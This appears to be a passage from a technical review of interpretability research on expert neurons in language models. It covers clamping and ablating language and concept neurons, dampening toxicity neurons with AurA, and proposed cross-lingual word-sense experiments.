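Kojima and colleagues also used both ends of the average precision ranking, because neurons whose activation drops for a language end up at the bottom. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring units, including some in the attention parts of the model, and clamped each at its median activation for the target language. The table shows how many of 100 texts generated by BLOOM-560M were then in that language.

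| Target language | No clamping | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 69 | 80 | 85 |
| French | 13 | 37 | 85 | 93 |
| Spanish | 9 | 72 | 69 | 97 |
| Chinese | 0 | 24 | 61 | 90 |
| German | 0 | 34 | 0 | 72 |
| Japanese | 0 | 60 | 0 | 74 |

For French and Chinese, the neurons at the bottom of the ranking had more effect than those at the top, and an ordinary list of experts would have left them out. BLOOM's developers don't list German or Japanese among its languages, but some text in both probably got into the training data.

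Clamping Spanish *language* experts made the model write Spanish 97 per cent of the time, although the same model wrote mostly English when Spanish *concept* experts were clamped. A general failure of clamping therefore doesn't explain why the concept experts fail to produce Spanish late in training. Most of the language experts were in the first and last few layers, whereas the concept experts that languages share are mainly in the middle layers.

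Expert neurons for a language can also affect the subject of a text. With Spanish experts clamped, one small model wrote a list of Latin American countries, and a BLOOM model wrote about Catalan politics until it began repeating one phrase. These subjects are typical of Spanish sources, so the neurons may respond to what people write about in Spanish as well as to the language. Identifying the neurons with translations of the same texts in every language would reduce this problem.

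#### Does the content survive?

Kojima and colleagues tested whether clamping could change the language while preserving the content by asking models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without saying which. With French experts clamped, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote French for 58 per cent of sentences in one collection, up from 1 per cent. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, rose from 4.1 to 21.5. BLOOM and XGLM, another multilingual model, sometimes switched language but did not translate. With German experts clamped, XGLM tended to write only the word "Deutsch".

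When the prompt did name a language, Llama 2 usually wrote in that language even with another language's experts clamped. Asked for German, it wrote in the clamped language at most 3 per cent of the time. The exception was a request for Japanese with Chinese experts clamped, which produced Chinese 96 per cent of the time, possibly because the two languages share many characters. Clamping German experts when the prompt already asked for German made the translation worse, lowering the BLEU score from 32.8 to 24.4.

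#### Other ways to find and use them

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score that does not require separate positives and negatives for each language. They measure the proportion pₖ of tokens in each language k for which a neuron's activation is above zero, rescale these proportions to add up to 1, and calculate the entropy:

LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy, and a low value means the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. A neuron active on 80 per cent of Spanish tokens and 10 per cent each of English and Chinese tokens scores 0.64, while one equally active in all three languages scores 1.10 (using natural logarithms). A neuron active on only 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 per cent of tokens would also score 0.64, so Tang and colleagues exclude neurons with low activation rates in all languages.

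Llama 2 sometimes answered questions in the wrong language. Raising these neurons to their average activation for the right language increased correct-language answers from 40 to 99 per cent in Indonesian and from 73 to 90 per cent in French. GPT-4 rated the answers' quality slightly higher in five of six languages and slightly lower in Vietnamese. In another example, the model answered a Spanish question about time management with relevant advice in Chinese, although its first word was the English "Time".

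*Language Arithmetics* adds a neuron's average activation in the target language to its current activation instead of replacing it. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 answer six simple questions in a different language from the one they were asked in, across 21 languages. Adding produced the right language 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for replacing. When the researchers also switched off neurons for the question's language, the figures rose to 55 and 43 per cent. Adding probably works better because the activation still varies with the context. It was less reliable for languages with little training data, so language experts have the same bias as concept experts.

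### When English experts reduce English

Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, clamped language experts in three larger models, Aya-8B, Bloom-7B and PolyLM-13B. They ranked neurons by AUROC and fixed each of the top neurons at its mean, using 100 neurons in Bloom-7B and 2,000 in the other two models. The target languages were English, German, French, Spanish and Japanese. Clamping made the target language more common in the output for nearly every combination of model and target.

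The exception was English in Aya-8B, where clamping English experts made English *less* common. Sundar and colleagues suggest that English is Aya's default and that the intervention moves the model away from it. This is plausible if the model writes English when no other language's neurons are active, because clamping English experts would then mainly disturb the model. English also has few specialised neurons in Llama models, which is consistent with this explanation. Tang and colleagues found only 836 for English in the largest Llama 2, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages, and *Language Arithmetics* reports 61 for English and 1,492 for Tibetan in Llama 3.1.

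But clamping English experts in BLOOM-560M raised English output from 50 to 85 per cent, so having a default language does not always lead to this result. The two studies used different models, rankings and numbers of neurons, any of which could explain the difference. Clamping random neurons in Aya and measuring the output language would show whether any large disturbance reduces English output.

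#### Better retrieval at the cost of perplexity

Clamping more neurons also raised the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text in the target language. So a model with its Spanish experts clamped is more likely to write Spanish, but it is worse at predicting Spanish text written by people.

Sundar and colleagues also averaged each model's final-layer vectors over a sentence and compared the results for 22 languages. In Bloom-7B, the average cosine distance between languages fell from 0.72 to 0.17. This drop may not reflect closer alignment of meaning, because fixing the same neurons in every sentence can bring vectors together without aligning their meanings. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a cosine distance of 1. Adding the same vector of length 2 to both, at right angles to each, reduces the distance to 0.2, even though the original vectors are no more similar than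 before.

Retrieval is a better test because the model has to distinguish one sentence from another. Given a Spanish sentence, it must pick the translation from a set of sentences in another language. Clamping Spanish experts improved accuracy by a median of 32 per cent in Aya and 14 per cent in Bloom, but by only 0.5 per cent in PolyLM. It also helped with some pairs that did not include Spanish, such as Hebrew and Persian. Clamping random neurons lowered accuracy in Aya and PolyLM and mostly made no difference in Bloom, so the gains depend on which neurons are clamped.

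One explanation is that clamping language experts removes some of the differences between languages, so the match depends more on the sentence's meaning. That would fit with separate neurons for language and meaning. However, the experiment measured how the models represent existing sentences, not whether they could write about a chosen concept in a chosen language.

### Setting the concept and the language separately

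The most direct evidence that a model can combine language and concept freely comes from replacing whole vectors instead of clamping neurons. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 one prompt that translates "book" from German into Italian and another that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the same layer of the second. When they did this in the early layers, the model still wrote the Chinese for "lemon". From layer 12 it wrote the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 the Italian for "book". In this task, the model determines the output language before the concept, and for several layers copying the vector changes only the language.

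To change the concept alone, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vectors at the word "lemon" with those for "book", and the model wrote "book" in Chinese. They then used an average over five prompts with different languages. If each vector is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part zᵢ, the average of k vectors is

z_C + (1/k) Σ zᵢ

so the concept remains intact while the language parts blend together. If concept and language were inseparable, averaging should produce a muddle. Instead, it made the right Chinese word more likely, in Llama 2 and several other models. Averaging over different prompts in the *same* pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the gain did not come simply from averaging out noise.

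The words were simple enough for a picture to illustrate, and the examples in the prompt made the output language clear. Word senses may be harder, since Körner and colleagues found that averaging changed the meaning from "avocado" to "attorney". A whole vector also includes every direction in the residual stream. The result makes it more likely that some set of neurons could control the concept alone, but it does not show that the 500 with the highest average precision do.

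*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) cites the BLOOM experiment, along with work on language experts, as evidence that language and meaning can often be separated, especially in languages with more training text. The BLOOM experiment sets only the concept, while Sundar and colleagues set only the language.

Newer studies come closer to testing both. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses directions to make text in 11 languages more positive or negative, and compares the results with unsteered text in each language, a baseline the BLOOM experiment lacks. In Icelandic, a direction derived from English words alone achieved the intended sentiment 62.3 per cent of the time, and one from several languages did better. But sentiment is much broader than a word sense, and these directions are not single neurons.

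Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, derived directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from stories in five languages. Directions derived without any stories in one language still separated the two sides of a pair in that language almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.997. The stories were synthetic and came from the same process in every language, which makes the task easier. This test also measures prediction, as average precision does, and the BLOOM experiment was meant to go beyond prediction.

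*CLaS-Bench* (2026) scores steered answers on both language and relevance, using 70 questions in 32 languages. The paper notes that earlier benchmarks tested concept steering only in English. The two scores distinguish a model that answers the question in Swahili from one that merely produces Swahili, but the answer's subject comes from the question rather than from concept neurons.

No published experiment seems to have clamped concept experts and language experts together. BLOOM-560M would be a natural starting point, because lists of both kinds of expert exist for it. A researcher could clamp earthquake experts found using Chinese sentences together with Kojima and colleagues' Spanish experts, so that no Spanish text was used to select the concept neurons. If concept and language can be controlled separately, the results should look something like this. The Spanish shares of 9 and 97 per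 cent are from Kojima and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

| Clamped | In Spanish | About earthquakes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| earthquake experts | 9% | 40% | 4% |
| Spanish experts | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| both sets | 97% | 40% | 39% |

If the earthquake experts work only by making English words more likely, the text in the last row will either return to English or stop being about earthquakes. The two lists may share a few units, which the researcher should leave out of both. The researcher should also check fluency, because the last row involves fixing about 2,500 units, and a text that only repeats "terremoto" would count as a success in every column.

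## Switching expert neurons off

Ablation tests whether a set of neurons is necessary for a concept by removing what the neurons contribute and checking whether the model gets worse at the concept. Clamping cannot show this, because it only tests whether the neurons are enough to bring the concept into a text, and the model may have other ways of writing about the same thing.

In 2022, Suau and colleagues reported that setting expert neurons to zero does not remove a concept effectively, although clamping them does add one effectively. They gave no figures, concepts or prompts, so the result may partly reflect how they tested it. For example, a model continuing "Once upon a time" might mention birds in only 1 per cent of its texts even with the neurons on. Reliably detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent would take nearly 5,000 texts with the neurons on and as many with them off. If a prompt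 produces mentions of birds in 80 per cent of texts, about two dozen texts of each kind would be enough to detect a fall to 40 per cent.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 in sentences about lead the metal and 1 in sentences about a lead in a race.

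| Method | Activation in metal sentences | Activation in race sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 2 |
| Dampening by half | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Zero and mean ablation both stop the neuron from distinguishing the senses, while dampening makes the difference smaller. This neuron is never at 0 in either kind of sentence, so zero ablation may push later layers further from the metal sense than an ordinary race sentence does.

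Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with the formula

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the new value, m is the midpoint of the neuron's two normal activations, and Δ is its activation in the opposite kind of sentence minus its activation in the current one. A dose λ of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the two kinds of sentence, and −1 gives the neuron the value it would have in the opposite kind. For a metal sentence in the example, m = 2 and Δ = −2, so zeroing the neuron gives a dose of −2. That is twice as far from the midpoint as a real race sentence, so zeroing replaces correct information with misleading information.

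Ahmad and his co-authors found that neurons specialised for the task they studied rarely rest at zero. Mean ablation gave a dose of about 0 on average but reached 5.1 for some pairs of sentences. The dose can be this high when a neuron's two normal activations are close together, because even a small departure from their midpoint is then large relative to the gap between them.

Zero is a reasonable choice for a neuron that is inactive on most tokens, because its usual output is already close to zero. It is a worse choice for a neuron with a high resting level. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later components outside their normal range. In image classifiers, however, *On the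 importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than substituting the mean.

The choice of reference text matters a great deal in mean ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the method deletes information that varies across the reference text and keeps information that is constant. Averaging only over sentences about the metal would fix the example neuron at 3, which is more like clamping it than removing it. So the reference text should include both senses, or be ordinary text in which the metal is rare.

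Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation from another sentence chosen at random. This keeps the value realistic, but if half of the sentences are about the metal, it leaves the example neuron at 3 half the time. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) also tests using a neuron's most common value as the replacement, which may suit neurons whose mean falls between two typical levels.

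### Why zeroing might not remove a concept

#### Other neurons carry it too

If either of two neurons is enough to make the model write about zinc, clamping one will make it do so, but ablating one will change nothing. Such redundancy would produce the pattern that Suau and colleagues reported. Some evidence suggests that information about word senses is redundant, since even the neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa classed as sense-blind usually carried enough information to identify the sense of an ambiguous noun. But this shows only that many neurons contain the information, and the model may not use all of them.

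A related explanation is that models choose words mainly by promoting good candidates rather than by suppressing bad ones. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites earlier work for this idea and tests both methods in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It reports that promoting useful units raised accuracy on one reasoning test from 70.8 to 82.8 per cent, while suppressing units raised it only to 71.6. On another test, the two methods did almost equally well. The suppressed units were the least important for the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when a researcher removes the experts for a concept.

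#### Later layers make up for the loss

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the most likely next token. Compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and so encourages a network to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar effects in several models after ablating single attention heads, but the repair was noisy and incomplete.

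Ahmad and colleagues argue that when a model seems to repair itself after an ablation, it has often just lost an opposing effect that was already there. Suppose an expert adds 5 to the model's score for "zinc", and a later neuron that takes the expert's output as input subtracts 2. Removing the expert also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The ablation therefore understates the expert's importance, even though no backup has switched on.

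They tested this in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of its preference for the right answer. They then varied the dose λ to these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the answer. The contribution was roughly a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

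where "own" is the unit's contribution at λ = 0 and γ is how strongly it depends on the ablated neurons. For 68 units, γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of them, so their support for the right answer grew as the original signal weakened. The other 16 passed the signal on.

The 81 units came from a list of units selected because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, so the proportion of opposing units may differ in other units. Nobody seems to have tested whether neurons for word senses also have units that oppose them. Compensation could explain why zeroing expert neurons had less effect than expected, but it is usually incomplete, so it probably can't explain a complete absence of effect.

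#### The model may not rely on its detectors

A neuron can respond reliably to a concept but have little influence on the output. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found neurons that respond to the agent of a sentence (the one performing the action) and others that respond to expressions of time. They set the weights of these neurons to zero, trained the models to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and compared their scores with those of intact models. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, on questions about the corresponding role.

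| Neurons removed | 0.4M parameters | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |

In the larger models, removing the agent neurons improved answers about agents, so these neurons are clearly not necessary. They may be redundant or may interfere with better ones. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and Pythia models, with five training runs each and random neurons as a control.

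Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that the time neurons matter at every size, but this is much less certain. The reported percentages fit a test of 500 questions, of which 41 were about time. If so, the time scores changed by only one or two answers. Each result also comes from a single training run per model. Because the models were trained after the ablation, they could have learned to work around the missing neurons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original model used them.

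#### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher could ablate the experts twice, once normally and once with all later neurons fixed at their original values. If the concept weakens more in the second case, later layers were compensating. If it doesn't, the researcher can ablate larger groups. If the neurons are redundant, this should have little effect until most of those carrying the concept are gone, while removing any number of detectors that the model ignores should have no effect. A small effect with later neurons fixed is not conclusive, because fixing them also blocks those that pass the signal on.

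Zeroing sometimes works, however. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that, in three models that process speech, deactivating the neurons for an emotion impaired recognition of that emotion, while amplifying them improved accuracy by about two to three percentage points. The task was to recognise an emotion already present in a recording, so ablation could remove the neurons' response to it.

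### Turning experts down instead of off

The most successful attempt to remove a concept with expert neurons uses dampening. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau and colleagues identified experts for toxic language using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. They then multiplied the activation of every MLP neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by

αₘ = 1 − 2(AUROCₘ − 0.5) = 2(1 − AUROCₘ)

AurA reduces a neuron's activation more the higher its AUROC. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.95 keeps 10 per cent of its activation, one at 0.75 keeps half, and one at 0.55 keeps 90 per cent. The method therefore has little effect on neurons that score above 0.5 only by luck. With this many sentences, a neuron that doesn't detect the sense but scores one standard error above chance keeps 97 per cent.

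The researchers gave each model 5,000 prompts and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. For zeroing, they tried different numbers of neurons and reported results for the number that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2.

| Model | Toxicity: original | Zeroing | AurA | Perplexity: original | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
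| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

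Zeroing had little effect in the first five models, as the 2022 result would suggest, but it worked better than AurA in Llama 2 and Mistral. Suau and his co-authors point out that Mistral uses a gated MLP. Llama 2 does too, so the failure they reported for GPT-2 may not apply to more recent designs. Zeroing did more harm than AurA in Llama 2, where it lowered the average score on reasoning tests from 53.1 to 48.9 per cent, while AurA lowered it to 52.9.

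In further tests on MPT-7B, the strength of the intervention mattered. Zeroing more than 2,000 experts raised perplexity and made the text *more* toxic. Halving the activations of up to about 4,000 experts worked much better, and the best setting cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3. This suggests that toxic language depends on thousands of neurons with some redundancy among them. Zeroing every neuron that scored above chance raised perplexity beyond 1,000, and so did dampening them all equally.

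Part of the damage may come from neurons that were already inactive. The scaling happens before the nonlinear function, which in GPT-2 is GELU. With α = 0.25, an activation of 4 becomes 1, and the neuron's output drops from 4.0 to 0.84. But an activation of −3 becomes −0.75, and the output changes from almost zero to −0.17. Dampening thousands of neurons can therefore change how the model processes text unrelated to the concept.

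Dampening random neurons raised perplexity but barely changed toxicity, so the reduction depends on choosing the right neurons. AurA also raised perplexity on toxic comments by a median of 193, meaning the models assigned such text a much lower probability. It failed against some prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish, perhaps because the comments used to find the experts did not cover those ideas.

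#### Work since 2024

*SGM* (2025) applies the same formula to models that handle images as well as text, but only to neurons above a chosen AUROC threshold. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compares halving a neuron's activation everywhere with halving it only within the range typical of the target concept. Across 14 classes, the narrower method did less damage to the other concepts. Rodríguez and colleagues use activation transport to prevent concepts from appearing as well as to add them.

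Suau and colleagues tested AurA only on toxicity, though they expected it to work for other concepts. Nobody seems to have tried it on word senses, which could be harder because they are narrower than toxicity. Removing the metal sense of "lead", for example, should not affect the word's other sense or related metals.

### Removing one sense of a word

Ait Hou and Hwa have come closest to such a test. In GPT-2, they compared neurons selective for one sense of a word with sense-blind and random neurons. They mean-ablated the neurons in all layers at once, but only at the position of the ambiguous word. The table shows the average change in perplexity over 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group. Specificity is the absolute difference between the perplexity changes for the two senses.

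| Neurons removed: | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Removing the neurons for sense B clearly made sentences with that sense harder to predict and hardly affected the other sense. The result for sense A is less clear, because removing its neurons raised perplexity by 0.55, as intended, but removing random neurons lowered it by 0.64, and the table gives no standard errors.

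A few unusual words could cause changes of this size. If one word's perplexity fell from 1,000 to 966, the average over 53 words would fall by 0.64. Using the logarithm of perplexity would reduce the influence of such words. Ait Hou and Hwa say that ablating selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones, but this figure averages the two senses. For sense A alone, ablating selective neurons was only about twice as specific as ablating random ones.

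Other measures support their conclusion. GPT-2's accuracy at choosing words that fit the sense was 73 per cent. It fell by 8 percentage points when they removed selective neurons, and by less than 1 point when they removed sense-blind ones. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons changed the output probabilities three to five times as much as removing the same number of sense-blind or random neurons. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

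Some of this difference may come from mean ablation itself. A selective neuron's activation is, by definition, far from its average across the two senses. If ablation replaces the activation with that average, it shifts the activation of a neuron with a sense selectivity index of 2 about 1.4 times as far, relative to its usual spread, as that of a neuron with an index of 0. Comparisons with random neurons should therefore match the size of this shift as well as the number of neurons.

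These results are still the best available evidence that a model needs some of its sense-selective neurons. But all the sentences were in English, so the neurons could be responding to a combination of the English word and its context.

### Removing neurons for a language

Ablation experiments across languages have mostly removed neurons for a language instead of neurons for a concept. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 44 Chinese sentences and their English counterparts, 32 pairs for finding the neurons and 12 for testing. They ranked neurons by

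|a × ∂L/∂a|

averaged over sentences, where a is the neuron's activation and L is the model's prediction loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the activation went to zero. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons for each language and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random neurons.

Removing Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average loss per token by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. Removing English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five models. In Llama 3.1 70B, it harmed Chinese more.

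The pattern changed when Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the languages. They tried both rankings on nine models. With the activation ranking, seven models showed damage specific to Chinese and seven showed damage specific to English. Which language seems to have its own neurons therefore depends on how researchers choose them. The test set also had only 12 sentences, and zeroing the neurons may have exaggerated the damage.

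The same caution applies to lists of concept experts, because average precision also ranks neurons by their activations alone.

### A cross-lingual test for word senses

To connect these results, an experiment would need to remove experts found in one language and measure how much worse the model then handles the same sense in others. A minimal version could use Spanish sentences to find experts for the metal sense of "lead" in BLOOM-560M, then test the model on English and Chinese sentences that are not translations of the Spanish ones. The ablation should replace each expert's activation with its mean over ordinary text in the test language.

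The researcher can measure how well the model predicts the words that follow "lead" or "铅" in existing sentences. Because the model doesn't have to generate text, this test avoids the main difficulty with clamping Spanish experts in BLOOM, which was that BLOOM tended to write in English and its output was hard to interpret.

For each language, the main result would be

D = (rise in loss on lead the metal) − (rise in loss on zinc)

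Subtracting the rise for zinc corrects for damage to text about metals in general. A second comparison, using text about a lead in a race, would show whether the damage extends to the other sense of "lead". The researcher should repeat the calculation with at least 100 sets of random neurons, matched to the experts by layer and by how far the ablation moves their activations. The value of D for the experts should exceed the values for nearly all the random sets in both English and Chinese.

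| The Spanish experts | Spanish, metal | English, metal | Chinese, metal | Zinc | Lead in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry the meaning in all three languages | worse | worse | worse | little change | little change |
| carry only the topic of metals | worse | worse | worse | worse | little change |
| matter only for Spanish | worse | little change | little change | little change | little change |
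| matter for text in general | worse | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| are redundant or unused | little change | little change | little change | little change | little change |

The Spanish column is essential, because an ablation that has no effect in Spanish can't show whether the languages share neurons. If that happens, the researcher could remove more neurons or rank them by their estimated effect on the loss. Another useful test would be to remove the experts found on both the Spanish and Chinese lists, then separately remove an equal number found only on the Spanish list. If the model relies on the same neurons in both languages, removing the shared experts should do more damage in Chinese than removing the Spanish-only ones.

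No published study seems to have run this test. Riemenschneider and Frank clamped their experts but did not report ablating them, Ait Hou and Hwa tested only English, and Wu and colleagues removed neurons for whole languages. The experts are already ranked, so each condition would take only one pass of a small model over a few hundred sentences.

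## Single neurons compared with groups, directions and learned features

The experiments on word senses rank neurons individually, even when they then clamp or ablate hundreds together. Individual ranking makes sense if a single neuron is a natural unit for a concept. But if the model spreads each concept over thousands of neurons, this ranking will identify a few of them and miss the pattern they form.

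### One neuron against a direction

Wu and colleagues compared the two directly, in the same study in which they ablated neurons for Chinese and English. To build a direction for Paris, they took a handful of sentences about the city in both languages, some of which described it without naming it. They averaged the model's residual-stream vectors over these sentences and subtracted the average for ten neutral sentences. They then added the difference d, rescaled, while the model wrote:

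h′ = h + c‖h‖ d/‖d‖

Here h is the original vector, ‖h‖ is the length of such vectors in that layer, and c is the strength. With c = 0.2, a story by Llama 3.1 8B about a woman drinking her morning coffee gained a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower and stayed fluent. With c = 0.35, the text only repeated "Paris" and "France". Clamping the single MLP neuron most selective for a concept made the text worse without introducing the concept.

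The rescaling makes the strength comparable between models. Adding the raw difference would have moved the vector by 12 to 27 per cent of its length, depending on the Qwen3 model. Results also depended on the layer, and directions worked best about four-fifths of the way through the network. Wu and colleagues therefore chose the layer and strength using some of their 24 concepts and tested them on the others. A concept passed if its direction favoured its own words over those of a paired concept (such as Tokyo for Paris), if the paired concept's direction did the reverse, and if random directions had no such effect. In five Qwen3 models, 71 to 100 per cent of concepts passed, compared with 25 to 88 per cent when the layer and strength were picked by hand.

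These controls rule out general damage to the text as the explanation, but not a direction that only promotes certain words, because the score for Paris counts the words "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French".

The study also found that the best single neurons were much less selective than they first appeared. It measured selectivity with d′, the difference between a neuron's average activations for two kinds of sentence, divided by the spread of its activations. In one representative model, d′ was about 6 on the sentences used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new ones. For several concepts, d′ on new sentences was lower than the score for made-up concepts used as a null test.

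For normally distributed activations, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, which is still a fair detector. The drop may also be due more to the size of the sentence sets than to the neurons. The directions came from only three to eight sentences per concept, and if the neuron search used similar numbers, chance alone could explain a d′ of 6. The best of 400,000 neurons that respond at random would have a d′ of about 7 with five sentences of each kind, but about 0.7 with 100 of each kind. The d′ of experts found with OneSeC sentences should therefore drop far less on new text.

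The steering comparison is also uneven because it tests one neuron against thousands of dimensions. It is evidence that a single neuron is not enough to produce a concept, but Suau and colleagues clamped dozens of neurons and never claimed that one was enough.

### How a group can work when its members don't

Superposition suggests why steering with dozens of neurons might work when steering with one fails. Suppose each of 100 neurons supports the metal lead and four other concepts, drawn at random from a thousand. Clamping one neuron adds one unit of support for each of its five concepts, and the text may well become muddled. Clamping all 100 adds 100 units for the metal and an average of only 0.4 for each other concept, so the group steers cleanly even though every neuron in it is polysemantic.

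A clamped group is in fact a kind of direction. Clamping k neurons in one layer changes the residual stream by

Σ (γₘ − aₘ)wₘ

where aₘ is the neuron's ordinary activation, γₘ is the clamped value (both measured after the nonlinear function), and wₘ is the neuron's column in W₂. The intervention therefore adds a weighted combination of k columns, in amounts that vary from token to token. Successful steering with 50 experts is therefore evidence about the combination, not about its members.

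One way to keep neurons as units is to split the mixed ones. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this for image models. It collects the inputs that activate a neuron most, groups them by which units in the previous layer caused the activation, and divides the neuron's incoming weights among the groups. The subunits add up exactly to the original neuron, so the network behaves as before. A language model would need a different grouping step, since its MLP neurons read from the residual stream, whose individual dimensions have no special meaning. But the idea suits multilingual experts well, because a neuron that responds to "lead" and "plomo" through entirely different inputs may be two separate word detectors combined.

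### Neurons change while behaviour stays the same

Changes in neurons during training give another reason not to treat particular neurons as a model's concepts. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, applied the method of calibrated profiles to OpenCoder-1.5B at 35 checkpoints over two trillion tokens. For each of 169 Python constructs, the "carriers" were the 7,373 neurons (5 per cent of the total) that responded most to the construct's role. For 16 constructs, the grammar determines some of the later tokens, such as the colon that ends the first line of a loop. The model's loss at those positions stopped falling within the first 4 per cent of training.

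The model depended more on the carriers as training went on. Removing them raised the loss by 0.06 more than removing random neurons did at 4 billion training tokens, by 0.25 more at 84 billion and by 0.40 more at the end. But the list of carriers kept changing for every construct. Only 14 per cent of the carriers found at 84 billion tokens were still on the list at the end, and removing the earlier set from the finished model was not clearly more damaging than removing random neurons.

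The turnover was not random, since 57 per cent of the neurons that left a construct's list later returned, compared with 17 per cent of matched neurons that were also off the list at the time. Wilam describes each checkpoint's list as a changing sample from a lasting pool of neurons able to carry the construct.

Directions probably change between checkpoints as well, so they are not clearly a better unit than single neurons. Linear probes identified the constructs almost perfectly at each trained checkpoint tested, but each checkpoint had its own probe. The full profile, which gives every neuron a weight and so amounts to a direction, kept changing along with the list. A direction fitted at one checkpoint may therefore work badly at a later one.

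The study covers one training run of one model. Its 5 per cent lists take in ten times as large a share of the network as 500 neurons do in BLOOM-560M, though stricter lists, down to the top 1 per cent, changed in much the same way. The change slowed for every construct in a final phase with a falling learning rate, but the mixture of training data changed at the same time. In BLOOM, the overlap between Spanish and Chinese experts barely changed after step 100,000, but the experts themselves may have changed. If both lists lost and gained the same neurons at the same time, that would be good evidence that the languages share them. Anyone with the saved scores from each checkpoint could check this.

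Wilam's study also includes a case similar to "house" and "casa". In OpenCoder's vocabulary, "for" at the start of an unindented line and "for" after an indent are separate tokens with unrelated starting vectors, though both begin a loop. Their carriers overlapped by 44 per cent of the attainable maximum at the first checkpoint and by 59 per cent at the end. The overlap grew for all twelve constructs with such a pair of tokens. This resembles what Riemenschneider and Frank saw between languages, and suggests that the partial merging of different tokens with the same role is not limited to multilingual models.

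### Small sets that control an answer

The best evidence in favour of neurons comes from studies that choose them for their effect on the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests how few neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". The researchers kept a chosen set of neurons, called a circuit, and replaced all others with their average activations. They scored the result with

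faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. If m is 4 with all neurons intact, 0 with none and 3.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating those 200 removed nearly all of the preference. Sparse autoencoder features did no better for the same number of units.

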